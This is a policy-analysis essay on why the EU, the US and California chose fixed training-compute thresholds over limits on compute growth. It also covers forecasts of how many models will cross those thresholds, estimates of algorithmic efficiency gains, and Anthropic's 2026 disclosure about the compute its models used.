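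### How compute entered the negotiations

A threshold became useful once Parliament's negotiators gave up on regulating every foundation model in the same way. Parliament, the Commission and the Council, which represents the member governments, usually settle the final text of an EU law in closed talks called trilogues. Spain, which chaired the Council in the second half of 2023, circulated a three-tier plan before the trilogue of 24 October. The European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023) describes the plan. All foundation models would have had some transparency duties, and "very capable" models, defined by computing power, would have had more. Another tier would have covered widely used systems, based on their number of business or private users.

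Kutterer, an expert on EU technology policy, has reconstructed the negotiations, though her account is not official. She found that compute entered the debate late and that the negotiators discussed thresholds between 10^21 and 10^26 FLOP, a 100,000-fold range. At the prices Jack Clark used in March 2024, a run of 10^21 FLOP cost about $700, so the lowest threshold would have covered student projects. No model then on the market would have reached the highest. The wide range suggests that the negotiators had not yet settled what the threshold was for. Kutterer links the idea to researchers on AI governance and notes that the law adopted the "simple" approach from *Frontier AI Regulation*.

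Industry groups objected at once. The European AI Forum and three companies, including the German developer Aleph Alpha, jointly rejected any definition based on compute, which they said would need constant updating and be easy to evade. They also denied any correlation between compute and capability. They were wrong about that, since larger training runs had regularly produced better models, but their complaint about updating was reasonable.

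Google made a better argument in *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023). It granted that scale and capability go together, but only while the model's design, training method and data stay the same. It gave the example of two models trained with equal compute, one with carefully checked data and continuous safety testing and the other with neither. A compute threshold would treat them alike. Google wanted any extra tier to depend on tests of what a model can do, which it compared to crash tests for cars, with voluntary codes to settle the details. The practical weakness of this proposal was that such tests were, as Google admitted, "very nascent", and a legislator who needed a definition by December could not use a test that nobody had agreed on.

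### France, Germany and Italy object

After the October trilogue, agreement on tiers seemed close. Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* explains that the stricter duties would have fallen mainly on the leading providers, most of them outside Europe. Spain presented a draft on 5 November. The talks stopped five days later because France, Germany and Italy refused to accept tighter rules for foundation models, according to Bareis (2023).

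In a joint paper, France, Germany and Italy argued that the danger lies in how people apply AI systems rather than in the technology itself, as Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models* reported. They wanted developers to follow a code of conduct under what they called mandatory self-regulation, with no sanctions at first. If the risk lies only in applications, there is no reason to regulate training, either with a threshold or a growth limit.

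That was the stated reason, but the likely motive was industrial. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) describes it as pressure from the countries' own AI companies. Germany had Aleph Alpha and France had Mistral, whose advisers included Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs. The governments may have sincerely believed that applications were the problem and also found that this belief suited their companies' interests.

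Other companies also objected. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2023) said on 23 November that nobody could measure whether a model was "very capable" or "high-impact", and that the concept was not future-proof. By then the Commission had offered a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the rules overall.

### From 10^26 to 10^25 in eight days

On 28 November, Spain sent the other governments a version of that compromise, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). It set the threshold for systemic risk at 10^26 FLOP, the same figure as in the American order of four weeks earlier. By 6 December, the figure was 10^25 in a leaked draft, the European Commission's *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023).

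| | Draft of 28 November | Draft of 6 December |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^26 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| What counts | Compute used for training | Cumulative compute used for training |
| Number of users | 10,000 registered business users in the EU created a separate presumption of market impact | No such presumption in the article on classification |
| Notice to the Commission | Within two weeks of meeting the condition | Also when the provider learns that the model will meet it |
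| Evaluation by standard methods | Every general-purpose model | Only models with systemic risk, which also need adversarial testing |
| Changing the threshold | Commission, by implementing act | Commission, by delegated act |

Spain told the governments that its draft contained "only very limited obligations". The December draft lowered the threshold and strengthened some of the duties above it. It kept the Commission's power to designate models below the threshold, and added a long description of systemic risks, including help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and models that copy themselves. It also no longer required developers of smaller models to evaluate them by standard methods, as the negotiators were concentrating the law on a few of the largest models.

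Neither draft explains why the threshold changed, but the definition of "high-impact capabilities" suggests a reason. Both drafts defined those capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. In late November 2023, the best-known such model was GPT-4, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. With a threshold of 10^26, the law would not have presumed that any of the models used as the standard had high-impact capabilities. A threshold of 10^25 included GPT-4 and probably few others.

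The European Commission's later explanation fits this reading. In its questions and answers on the law, the Commission wrote that the initial threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies were developing, and that reaching it cost tens of millions of euros. But the Commission published this official reason after the threshold was set, and it could have described the purpose in the same words if the number had stayed at 10^26.

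The American threshold is ten times the European one, possibly because the White House wanted notice of models that did not exist yet, while the EU wanted to regulate the best models already on sale.

Parliament and the Council reached their deal on 8 December after more than 37 hours of talks, Agence Europe reported. The negotiators kept the figure of 10^25.

### Who would be able to move the threshold

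The negotiators expected the threshold to become outdated, and both drafts let the Commission change it. The institutions disagreed about who would control those changes. A committee of national officials usually votes on an implementing act before the Commission adopts it. The Commission adopts a delegated act itself, and Parliament or the Council can then object. Spain told the governments on 28 November that it would insist on implementing acts, which give member states more influence, but would have to concede some of them to Parliament. The final text lets the Commission change the compute threshold through delegated acts.

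The European Commission later said that its Joint Research Centre was studying how to classify models, but it has been slow to use its power to change the threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April 2026 that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and national governments had asked it to.

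The dispute over updating suggests that the negotiators worried the law would regulate too many models, or the wrong ones, as the technology advanced. The drafts treat faster growth at the frontier as a reason to adjust the law and do not mention slowing that growth instead.

### What lobbying can explain

Lobbying affected the AI Act. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that investigates corporate influence in Brussels, found that Google and Microsoft had argued against Parliament's plans for general-purpose AI, as TIME reported in 2023. Their lobbyists said that such systems become dangerous only in high-risk uses, often in products that smaller companies build with them. Accepting that argument would have moved most of the legal burden from model developers to their customers.

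European companies, through the European AI Forum, proposed dividing developers by openness instead of compute. A developer that published its model and documentation would have had few duties, while one that kept its model closed would have faced outside testing before release and independent audits afterwards. This would have placed heavier duties on OpenAI and Google, which kept their best models closed, than on Mistral, which published its model weights.

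The final law includes some of what these companies wanted. Parliament gave up the broad duties it had sought for all foundation models, codes of practice became a way to show compliance, and open models below the threshold were exempted from several requirements. The tiers also made the deal easier for France and Germany to accept. In December 2023 no European model was known to exceed 10^25 FLOP, although a Mistral model may have done so by the following spring.

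But lobbying is a poor explanation for the compute threshold itself. Google and the European AI Forum opposed defining models by compute, and DIGITALEUROPE rejected the category that the threshold was meant to identify. They lost that argument and also failed to stop the negotiators from lowering the threshold tenfold in the final days, which made the law stricter. The record shows that companies weakened the duties attached to the threshold, but not that they defeated a limit on compute growth, because no one in these negotiating papers had proposed one.

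### SB 1047's changing definition

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. His first draft used the federal figure of 10^26 operations. It also covered a model trained with less compute if its developer could reasonably expect it to perform about as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024.

That clause made the bill's coverage depend on capability. As training methods improved, developers would have needed less compute to match a large 2024 model, but the bill would still have covered the models they trained. Start-ups and open-source developers objected that it would eventually cover cheap, ordinary models. In June 2024, Wiener removed the clause and added the $100 million training-cost test.

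The amendment reversed how the law's reach would have changed over time, because the cost test would have raised the effective compute threshold as chips became cheaper. Wiener could promise small companies that the bill would never cover them, but in exchange he gave up much of its ability to keep covering dangerous capabilities as they became cheaper to produce.

Wiener defended the remaining number in a letter to Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that had attacked the bill. According to ABC News, he wrote that a threshold of 10^26 would exclude many models that "lack the ability to cause critical harm". He added that developers had already tested the existing public models for highly hazardous capabilities, and that the bill would not cover those models. The White House's reasoning was similar, though Wiener seems to have stated it more plainly than anyone in the Biden administration.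 This reasoning supports a high threshold but does not establish how dangerous a model above it would be, which Wiener left to testing.

Ben Horowitz, the firm's co-founder, objected to limiting "how much math you're allowed to do" and asked what would happen if curing cancer took a model trained with 10^26 operations. The bill would have let anyone train that model if they took reasonable care. His complaint would have been accurate about a limit on compute growth. After seeing this reaction to a threshold, a legislator could easily guess how the industry would react to an actual limit, though there is no evidence that Wiener ever considered one.

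Most of the later debate was about other parts of the bill. In July, Anthropic said it would support SB 1047 only with amendments. It wanted the state to punish companies whose carelessness led to a disaster, instead of prescribing and enforcing safety practices in advance, and it opposed the state agency the bill would create. In August, the legislature dropped that agency, narrowed the Attorney General's power to sue before any harm occurred, and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with one to take "reasonable care". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

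OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter dated the same day, 21 August. It argued mainly that the federal government should regulate the risks of frontier AI, and it warned that the bill could slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. A week earlier, eight Democratic members of Congress from California had written to ask Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. They thought it focused on extreme and hypothetical dangers, relied on safety standards that did not yet exist, and threatened open-source development. These objections would have applied at least as strongly to a state law that limited the growth of training runs.

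### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected to using size as a measure of risk. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also criticised the bill for ignoring how people used a model, because its strict standards would have applied to a large model doing something trivial but not to a small one making critical decisions. He accepted that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based on better evidence.

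The first of these objections also applies to a growth limit, which would restrict the largest runs but would not cover a small model trained to design pathogens. The second applies even more strongly, because a growth limit takes effect before a model has any use. Newsom also worried about holding back innovation, which a growth limit would do deliberately.

A growth limit would assume that the capabilities worth delaying come mostly from the largest training runs, and Newsom was unwilling to base SB 1047, a much milder law, on that assumption. Supporters of a growth limit could still argue that it would work even if it missed a few dangerous models, because it would use size to slow the whole field and give safety research time to catch up. SB 1047 used size to decide which models might cause a disaster, so every dangerous small model was a failure of the law.

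The governor may have had motives for the veto beyond those he gave in his message. Two weeks earlier, he said at a technology conference that he was concerned about a chilling effect on the industry, particularly on open-source developers. In the message, he noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. If he feared that companies would leave, he had a reason to veto the bill regardless of his views on compute.

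Newsom's veto explains why California's threshold did not become law, but not why the legislature chose a threshold. He was judging the bill, not comparing it with a limit on compute growth.

### Arguments that came after the choice

Much of the best-known defence of compute thresholds was written after the decisions it defends. Heim and Koessler argued for them as an initial filter in 2024, after the American order and the EU's political deal. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* suggested a threshold above GPT-4 and below GPT-5, because GPT-4 could not design biological weapons and its successors might. The White House seems to have wanted something very close to this, but the article is a commentator's argument, not a record of anyone's decision.

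Sara Hooker, who led the research division of the AI company Cohere, co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*, though the paper notes that not every author endorsed every claim. In July 2024, she called compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", ABC News reported. In the same article, Yacine Jernite of the AI company Hugging Face said that the measure had emerged in good faith before the Biden order but was already becoming obsolete. Anthony Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the pause letter, called it roughly the best measure available, although it did not pause AI development.

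The practical advantages of using compute as a measure, which commentators often cite, don't explain why governments chose thresholds over growth limits, since both designs share them. Anderljung and colleagues listed several of these advantages before any government had acted. Exempting small developers doesn't explain the choice either, since a growth limit would bind only the companies with the largest runs.

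Of the reasons officials gave, only those about purpose favor a fixed threshold over a growth limit. Officials in Washington wanted information about future models. The EU's negotiators wanted extra duties for the most advanced models, and Wiener wanted developers to test large models and take reasonable care. A fixed threshold served all of these aims, none of which a growth limit would have served directly.

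### How much the silence about growth limits proves

No proposal to limit the growth of training compute, and no rejection of one, appears in the April 2023 letter from members of Parliament, the questions Spain put to the other governments in November, or the classification rules of December. Officials may never have considered the idea, but its absence from these documents doesn't prove that.

A few papers are too little evidence to show whether officials considered limits on compute growth, because they are a small part of what three governments produced. Committee hearings, rejected amendments and responses to public consultations could all contain a discussion that these papers lack. The Commission's formal impact assessment is less likely to contain one, because it dates from 2021, before anyone had proposed such limits. Trilogues take place behind closed doors, and Kutterer had to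 rely on a leaked draft even to describe the final deal. The public can't begin to request most of the Biden White House's internal records until January 2030, five years after the end of the administration.

The papers' silence about a growth limit is strong evidence that officials never considered one only if officials who had considered it would probably have mentioned it. Suppose, for illustration, that officials who had considered and rejected a growth limit would have mentioned it in papers like these one time in five, while officials who had never considered one would not have mentioned it. Someone who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely should then lower the probability that officials had considered it only slightly, from 50 to 44 percent.

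Limits on compute growth would probably leave few traces in the drafting record, because negotiating papers cover the points in dispute, and nobody needs to argue in writing against an idea that no party at the table supports. Even a modest provision needs a sponsor. LawAI, a legal research group, has warned that without champions, clauses for updating thresholds would probably drop out of California's AI policy. A growth limit was far more controversial than an updating clause, and no member of any of the three governments is known to have championed such a limit.

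Some officials had probably still heard of the idea. OpenAI had raised it in public in 2023, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, met leaders in Washington and several European capitals that spring. Officials had certainly heard of the six-month pause. Senator Richard Blumenthal opposed stopping, and said at a hearing he chaired in May 2023 that the rest of the world would not wait and that America's adversaries were moving ahead. He favoured safeguards instead. His argument also applies to a growth limit, at least one that a single country adopts alone. But he was one senator, speaking about a moratorium, and he had no part in choosing any of the three thresholds.

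## Measurements of how fixed thresholds age

All three texts let officials change the thresholds, so their drafters expected the numbers to go out of date. Researchers have since tried to measure how quickly larger training runs bring ordinary models above a threshold and how quickly better methods allow capable models to stay below it.

### Counting the models above the threshold

In April 2025, Kumar and Manning forecast that 103 to 306 foundation models would exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26, the figure in the American order and in SB 1047. Both are 90 percent ranges. To make these forecasts, they projected the total compute that developers would use for training each year, divided it among models of different sizes in roughly the same proportions as in the past, and counted the models above each threshold.

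They also found that each year adds more new models to the count than the year before. This happens because small training runs greatly outnumber large ones. When all runs grow together, a fixed threshold covers only a few of the largest at first, but later it also covers runs of the size that many developers carry out.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) first calculates the size of each year's largest training run from the cost of the computing cluster, the operations a dollar of hardware buys and the length of the run. It then assumes that smaller runs will be distributed below the largest much as they were from 2010 to 2024. In the median scenario, the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year. In the conservative scenario, investment levels off once companies finish the clusters they are already building. In the aggressive scenario, investors pay for a trillion-dollar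 cluster by 2030.

| Scenario | Notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | about 80 | 528 |

The median scenario reaches 80 models by 2028, which probably puts it near the top of Kumar and Manning's range by the end of that year. In that scenario, training alone would take around 50 gigawatts of electricity in 2030, about half of what Epoch AI expected all AI data centers in the world to have. Its researchers had already cut their spending assumptions after seeing how much power the first version implied.

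In 2024, no public model had reached 10^26, so even the conservative figure of 61 would be a large increase. Raising the threshold would not help for long. Epoch AI expected the first models above 10^27 about a year after the first above 10^26, and more than 100 of them by 2030. A regulator that wanted to supervise a dozen models closely would have to keep raising the threshold or hire many more people.

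These forecasts imply that the crowding that makes a fixed threshold expensive to administer would affect a growth limit too. Under Nardo's limit of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, the largest legal run grows by 58 percent annually. If the number of operations a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, the cost of that run rises by only about 14 percent a year. Epoch AI estimates that spending on the largest cluster has historically grown about threefold a year. More and more companies could therefore afford to train at the ceiling, and inspectors would have more of them to check each year. A missed violation would also matter more than it does under a fixed threshold.

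Epoch AI has also published a list of actual models, which runs to mid-2025. It has 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that might have reached that level but that the researchers could not confirm. About eighteen months after negotiators in Brussels chose this threshold, it covered models from Mistral in France, ByteDance and Huawei in China, and Aramco, the Saudi oil company. The largest run on the list, Grok-3, used 46 times as much compute as the threshold.

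The count of 33 is inexact. Epoch AI gives a high-precision estimate for only nine of the models. It labels ten as speculative, and for eight of those it gives no figure but argues that each model must have exceeded 10^25 because it performed well and its developer had enough chips.

### Thresholds that move with the frontier

A relative threshold avoids most of the growth in the number of models covered. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, a threshold set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run would cover 14 to 16 new models each year from 2025 to 2028, with hardly any trend.

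Epoch AI's forecast includes a similar quantity, the number of notable models released each year with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. In the median scenario, it grows by 11 percent a year, to 11 models in 2030. That supports Kumar and Manning's finding, but the other scenarios give 3 and 56 models in 2030. The count stays steady only if compute stays about as concentrated as it has been. If many companies catch up with the leader, a relative threshold will also cover many models.

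A relative threshold can also use rank or percentile. Epoch AI's database defines frontier models as those that ranked in the top 10 by training compute when they were released. Sara Hooker has proposed a percentile, so that the rules would cover a fixed share of each year's models. The number covered would then rise with the number of releases, which grows 18 percent a year in Epoch AI's extrapolation.

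These designs are clearly better than a fixed number for keeping a regulator's workload manageable, and the steady count of models is the best evidence in their favour. But a steady count doesn't guarantee a steady level of risk, because the threshold rises with the largest run whether or not models below it have become dangerous. Better algorithms have probably made many of those models more capable than the ones the threshold used to cover.

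### How fast training gets more efficient

To measure efficiency, researchers have to compare models released years apart, but the tests keep changing. A benchmark that was hard in 2023 may be useless by 2025 because every new model gets nearly full marks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by placing models and benchmarks on one scale. If an old model and a newer one took the same test, and the newer one and the newest took a harder test, a statistical model can use the overlap to estimate how the oldest compares with the newest. The method gives each model a capability score and each benchmark a difficulty score, without assuming anything about how capability grows with time or compute.

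The researchers then compared the capability scores with estimates of the compute each model had used, and worked out how much of the improvement came from larger runs and how much from better software. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that, each year, developers can reach the same capability with about a sixth of the training compute they needed a year earlier.

If C0 is the compute that a capability needs today and g is the yearly gain in efficiency, then after t years it needs

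C(t) = C0 / g^t.

With g = 6, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP needs 10^26 / 36, or about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, two years later. A new model could then match one that had just reached the American order's threshold, while staying well under even the European threshold.

The rate is in dispute. Before this result, Epoch AI put the range of existing estimates at 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. An often-cited 2024 paper, also led by Ho, had found a rate of about threefold, but its data ended in 2023 and covered only pre-training. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, finds a much higher rate of between 16-fold and 60-fold for models released from 2023 to 2025, with post-training included. It measures "catch-up" progress, which is how quickly the least compute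 any model has used to reach a given level of capability falls over time.

| Yearly gain | Where the figure comes from | Compute needed after two years for what took 10^26 FLOP | Time until it needs less than 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8× | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 3.1 × 10^25 | 3.9 years |
| 3× | The 2024 paper led by Ho | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 years |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
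| 16× | MIRI, low | 3.9 × 10^23 | 10 months |
| 60× | MIRI, high | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months |

The top figure is probably too high as a general rate. A reader who commented on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok-3 drive the result. Their developers are widely thought to have made up for mediocre methods with a great deal of compute, so the next model at the same level looks like a huge advance. The reader expected a result close to the earlier estimates if those two models were excluded. The catch-up rate still matters to a regulator, because if a large, inefficiently trained model is the first to show a dangerous ability, the regulator has to account for how quickly the next developer can match it with less compute.

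*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* raises a deeper objection. It argues that three estimates that agree on a rate of roughly threefold a year measure different things. Two measure the efficiency of training, while the third measures the cost of running models. The essay attributes most of the fall in that cost to distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger, better one. The low cost of a distilled model therefore depends on someone having already paid for the larger one.

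The sixfold figure is therefore uncertain, but the choice among these figures affects how soon a threshold fails more than whether it does. Even at 1.8-fold a year, the slowest rate in the table, capabilities that once needed 10^26 FLOP would need less compute than the EU's threshold in under four years.

### Anthropic's disclosure

These estimates depend on knowing how much compute companies used. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with under 10^26 operations. Kaplan said public estimates of their compute had typically been too high, and that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to recent gains in capability, but still called compute perhaps the most important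 resource for AI research.

*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum thread that collected some early reactions, quotes Anthropic as saying that many of the models used "considerably less" than 10^26. It also reports a clarification that the figure includes post-training, so the company did not lower the total by leaving out the later stages of training.

Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of this kind, had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations in an 8-bit number format, on about 50,000 H100 chips. After the disclosure, Nesov halved the estimate to 25,000 chips and guessed that Anthropic had used a 16-bit format instead. The format matters because a chip typically performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. A threshold that counts both kinds equally can therefore cover an 8-bit run but not a 16-bit run on the same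 chips for the same number of days.

Outside estimates of compute would run high for developers with unusually good training methods. Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores by fitting a curve to models whose compute is known, so a model that reaches high scores with less compute than usual gets an estimate that is too high. In Epoch AI's own checks, the method estimated 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V2, whose developer, the Chinese company DeepSeek, is known for efficient training. The true figure was 1.0 × 10^24. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, the method estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold, while the true figure of 7.9 × 10^24 is below it.

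To limit this problem, Epoch AI fitted its curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It declined to estimate Gemini 2.0 Pro's compute this way because the model was newer than the others and the estimate would have been too high. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, curves fitted to last year's models will overstate the compute of this year's models about sixfold, well above the method's average error, a factor of 2.2.

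The disclosure weakens any count that relies on such estimates, especially at 10^26 FLOP. Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 are the only models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list with estimates above that figure. The Opus 4 estimate is marked speculative and rests partly on the assumption that Anthropic had scaled up from its earlier models. Anthropic's statement covers models released in 2026, so it doesn't refute that estimate, but it is a reason to doubt it. Epoch AI's forecast of about 30 models by the start of 2027 also looks less reliable. If the largest run had grown 4.6-fold in the year after Grok-3, it would have reached about 2.1 × 10^27 FLOP by February 2026. The largest run known in July 2026 was a quarter of that size. Other developers may have kept bigger runs secret, and Nesov thinks Anthropic's own top models, Mythos and Fable, probably exceeded 10^26 FLOP.

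If researchers overestimated how much compute recent models used, their efficiency estimates are off in the other direction. They attributed too little progress to better methods, so the true yearly gain in efficiency may be higher than estimated.

If the American order had still been in force in 2026 with its original threshold, it would have exempted most of Anthropic's new models, including some of the best in the world. The European threshold is ten times lower and probably still covered the larger ones. A relative threshold would not have solved this. Set at one tenth of the largest known run, xAI's Grok 4, it would have been about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and a Claude model trained with "considerably less" than 10^26 could easily have fallen below it. In that case, the size of xAI's run would have exempted a rival model that needed less compute to perform as well or better.

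### Hooker's critique and the reply

Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (July 2024) is the best-known case against compute thresholds. It argues mainly that the relationship between compute and risk changes too quickly for anyone to write a number into law. Better data, better training methods and improvements made after training had all reduced the compute needed for good performance. The paper adds that researchers could not reliably predict which abilities would appear at which scale, so governments had no sound way to choose 10^26 over a higher or lower figure, and none had explained its choice.

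The examples came from a public leaderboard of open models, where small models increasingly beat large ones. Llama-3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B easily outperformed BLOOM 176B, which has about 22 times as many parameters.

These comparisons are less damaging than they look, because they use parameter counts, while the laws count operations. Meta trained its small model on far more data than older models of that size had received. Epoch AI puts the training compute of Llama-3 8B at 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Falcon 180B was trained on about 3.5 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP by the approximation C = 6ND. Llama-3 8B therefore beat a model with 22 times as many parameters but only about five times the training compute. That is still a gain in efficiency, and it supports Hooker's general point.

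Heim and Koessler replied to Hooker in the August 2024 version of their paper. They agreed that she had raised some relevant challenges, but thought her essay lacked nuance about what training compute is good for and misdescribed the regulations that use it. They see a compute threshold as an "initial filter" that only selects models for testing, and think the test results should then determine what the developer has to do. They conceded that other measures, such as capability tests and "effective compute" (compute adjusted for better algorithms), track risk more closely. But those measures are much harder to obtain, and most are unavailable before training.

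The reply works well when a threshold covers too many harmless models, because their developers face some extra paperwork and testing, and regulators can drop requirements that prove unnecessary. It works less well when the threshold misses a dangerous model, because nobody takes the closer look that was supposed to correct the error. Heim and Koessler expected better algorithms to weaken the link between compute and risk gradually. Sixfold a year is gradual for an engineer who reads every new paper, but not for the European Commission, which still had the original threshold in place two years after the law took effect.

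Hooker was right about the direction of change, and Anthropic's disclosure is stronger evidence for that than anything available in 2024. This doesn't mean governments should have used no threshold. Hooker proposed one that adjusts automatically each year and applies to an index of several measures instead of compute alone. Heim and Koessler also wanted regulators to update the number and combine it with other measures. Hooker disagreed with them mainly about whether the fixed numbers were good enough to start with. The answer depends on whether one worries more about extra work for companies or about missing a model.

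Hooker pointed out that the thresholds count the compute used to train a model but not the compute used to run it. This has since become more important because developers have learned to improve answers by letting a model write out long chains of reasoning before it responds. If Llama 3.1 405B writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning for one question, at two operations per parameter for each token, that takes about 8 × 10^15 FLOP. Its users could ask more than four billion such questions before they had used as much compute as Meta did on training, and the model's legal status would not change.

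This also makes training compute harder to estimate. Epoch AI did not try to infer the training compute of o1, o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro from their scores, because the scores partly reflect computing done at the time of the answer. Even within training, the number of operations can be a poor guide to how much a model improves. Heim and Koessler left out post-training because it added so little compute, at most about 14 percent in the cases they knew, but they noted that it could improve a model as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

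### What better algorithms would do to a growth limit

A limit on compute growth would not stop any of these efficiency gains. Growth in effective compute is growth in compute multiplied by growth in efficiency. Without a limit, fourfold annual growth in compute and sixfold annual growth in efficiency produce 24-fold annual growth in effective compute. Nardo's limit cuts annual compute growth to 1.58-fold, but effective compute still grows about 9.5-fold a year.

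Under the limit, advances that would otherwise take two years would take about two years and ten months. If efficiency improved threefold a year instead of sixfold, they would take about three years and two months, and if algorithms never improved, they would take six years. Efficiency gains therefore remove most of the delay that the limit would cause without them, though ten months is still useful to anyone who wants more time for safety research.

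If a regulator instead limited growth in effective compute to 0.2 orders of magnitude a year while algorithms improved sixfold a year, it would have to make companies shrink their largest runs almost fourfold every year. It would also need to measure algorithmic efficiency accurately enough to defend the figure in court, and the spread of estimates in the table above suggests that nobody can do that yet.

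This arithmetic assumes that efficiency improves at the same rate with or without the limit, but a limit could speed up or slow down that improvement. Efficiency might improve faster if companies used the chips they can't use for a bigger run to experiment on better methods. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would prevent this by restricting all the compute a company uses to improve capabilities, including experiments, while leaving it free to use the rest for safety work and serving customers. They admit that the boundary is fuzzy and would rather count too many activities than too few.

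However, if developers make many of their low-compute models by distillation, training them to imitate models that took more compute, then slowing the largest runs would eventually slow the smaller ones too. Better methods also help large runs as much as small ones, so the most capable model at any time may still need a lot of compute. Nesov made this argument when backslashN called Anthropic's disclosure really bad news for international agreements based on checking compute. Nesov reasoned that if Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP. Both inputs are guesses, but the logic is sound. Compute rules are better at delaying the first model with a given ability than at stopping others from copying it later.

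Efficiency gains therefore weaken both designs, but in different ways. A fixed threshold misses strong models trained with less compute, and it covers more and more ordinary ones as training runs grow. A growth limit would still delay the largest runs, but the models it permitted would become more capable every year.

A weak link between compute and capability is a bigger problem for a growth limit than for a fixed threshold, because no later test corrects the limit's mistakes. A company with a harmless model above the ceiling would have to wait for the ceiling to rise.

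### What lawmakers could have known

These measurements help assess whether a growth limit would have worked, but they can't explain why governments chose fixed thresholds in 2023 and 2024, because they came later. Kumar and Manning published their forecast eighteen months after Biden signed the order, and Anthropic made its disclosure more than two years after Newsom vetoed SB 1047.

Lawmakers knew about the general problem, even without the numbers. The AI Act names algorithmic improvements as a reason to change its threshold. The benchmark clause that Scott Wiener removed from SB 1047 would have dealt with these improvements directly. If algorithmic efficiency grew sixfold a year, by 2026 the clause would have covered models trained with as few as about 2.8 × 10^24 operations.

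## Proposals to limit growth and the arguments over them

In 2023, a legislator who wanted to slow the growth of training runs could have copied the basic design of either of two proposals, though neither was ready to enact. Nardo had published a growth limit, and Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil had drafted a treaty with a global cap.

### The proposals of 2023

Nardo's target was for "humanity", meaning all nations, organisations and individuals, to keep the growth rate of machine-learning training runs below 0.2 orders of magnitude a year from 2020 until 2050. Nardo took the rate from Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, and the format from the climate movement's target of limiting global warming to 2°C. The climate target gives governments and companies a shared number to check their plans against, without prescribing what any country should do. Nardo wanted the 0.2 figure to serve the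 same purpose, and called it a target and not a policy proposal.

Nardo deliberately left the measure out of the sentence and separately suggested one, a model's "training footprint". This is the total number of operations used to train the model after initialisation, when its parameters get their first values. Because the count starts at initialisation, a company can't reset it by releasing a model and then training it further. On Nardo's curve, the ceiling rises from 10^24 FLOP in 2022 to about 6 × 10^24 in 2026 and about 4 × 10^29 in 2050.

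One reader objected that if the ceiling rose more slowly than hardware improved, unused compute would build up, which researchers call an overhang. Anyone who broke the rule could then jump far ahead in a single run. Nardo replied that the ceiling rises faster than hardware improves, because it doubles every 18 months while the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

That answers only part of the objection, because companies also buy more chips each year. After three years of fourfold growth, a company that broke the rule could make six years of permitted growth in one run. The same reader suggested a compromise in which the ceiling rises more slowly than compute currently grows, but fast enough to close the gap eventually.

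The overhang objection is weaker than it appears, because nearly every way of slowing AI creates an overhang. Larsen, Lifland and Westover point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026) that an overhang does net harm only if the later burst of progress outweighs the time gained beforehand. A government that lifted the ceiling gradually might avoid the burst.

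OpenAI's 2023 suggestion of an agreed limit among leading developers came without a rate, a starting point or a means of enforcement.

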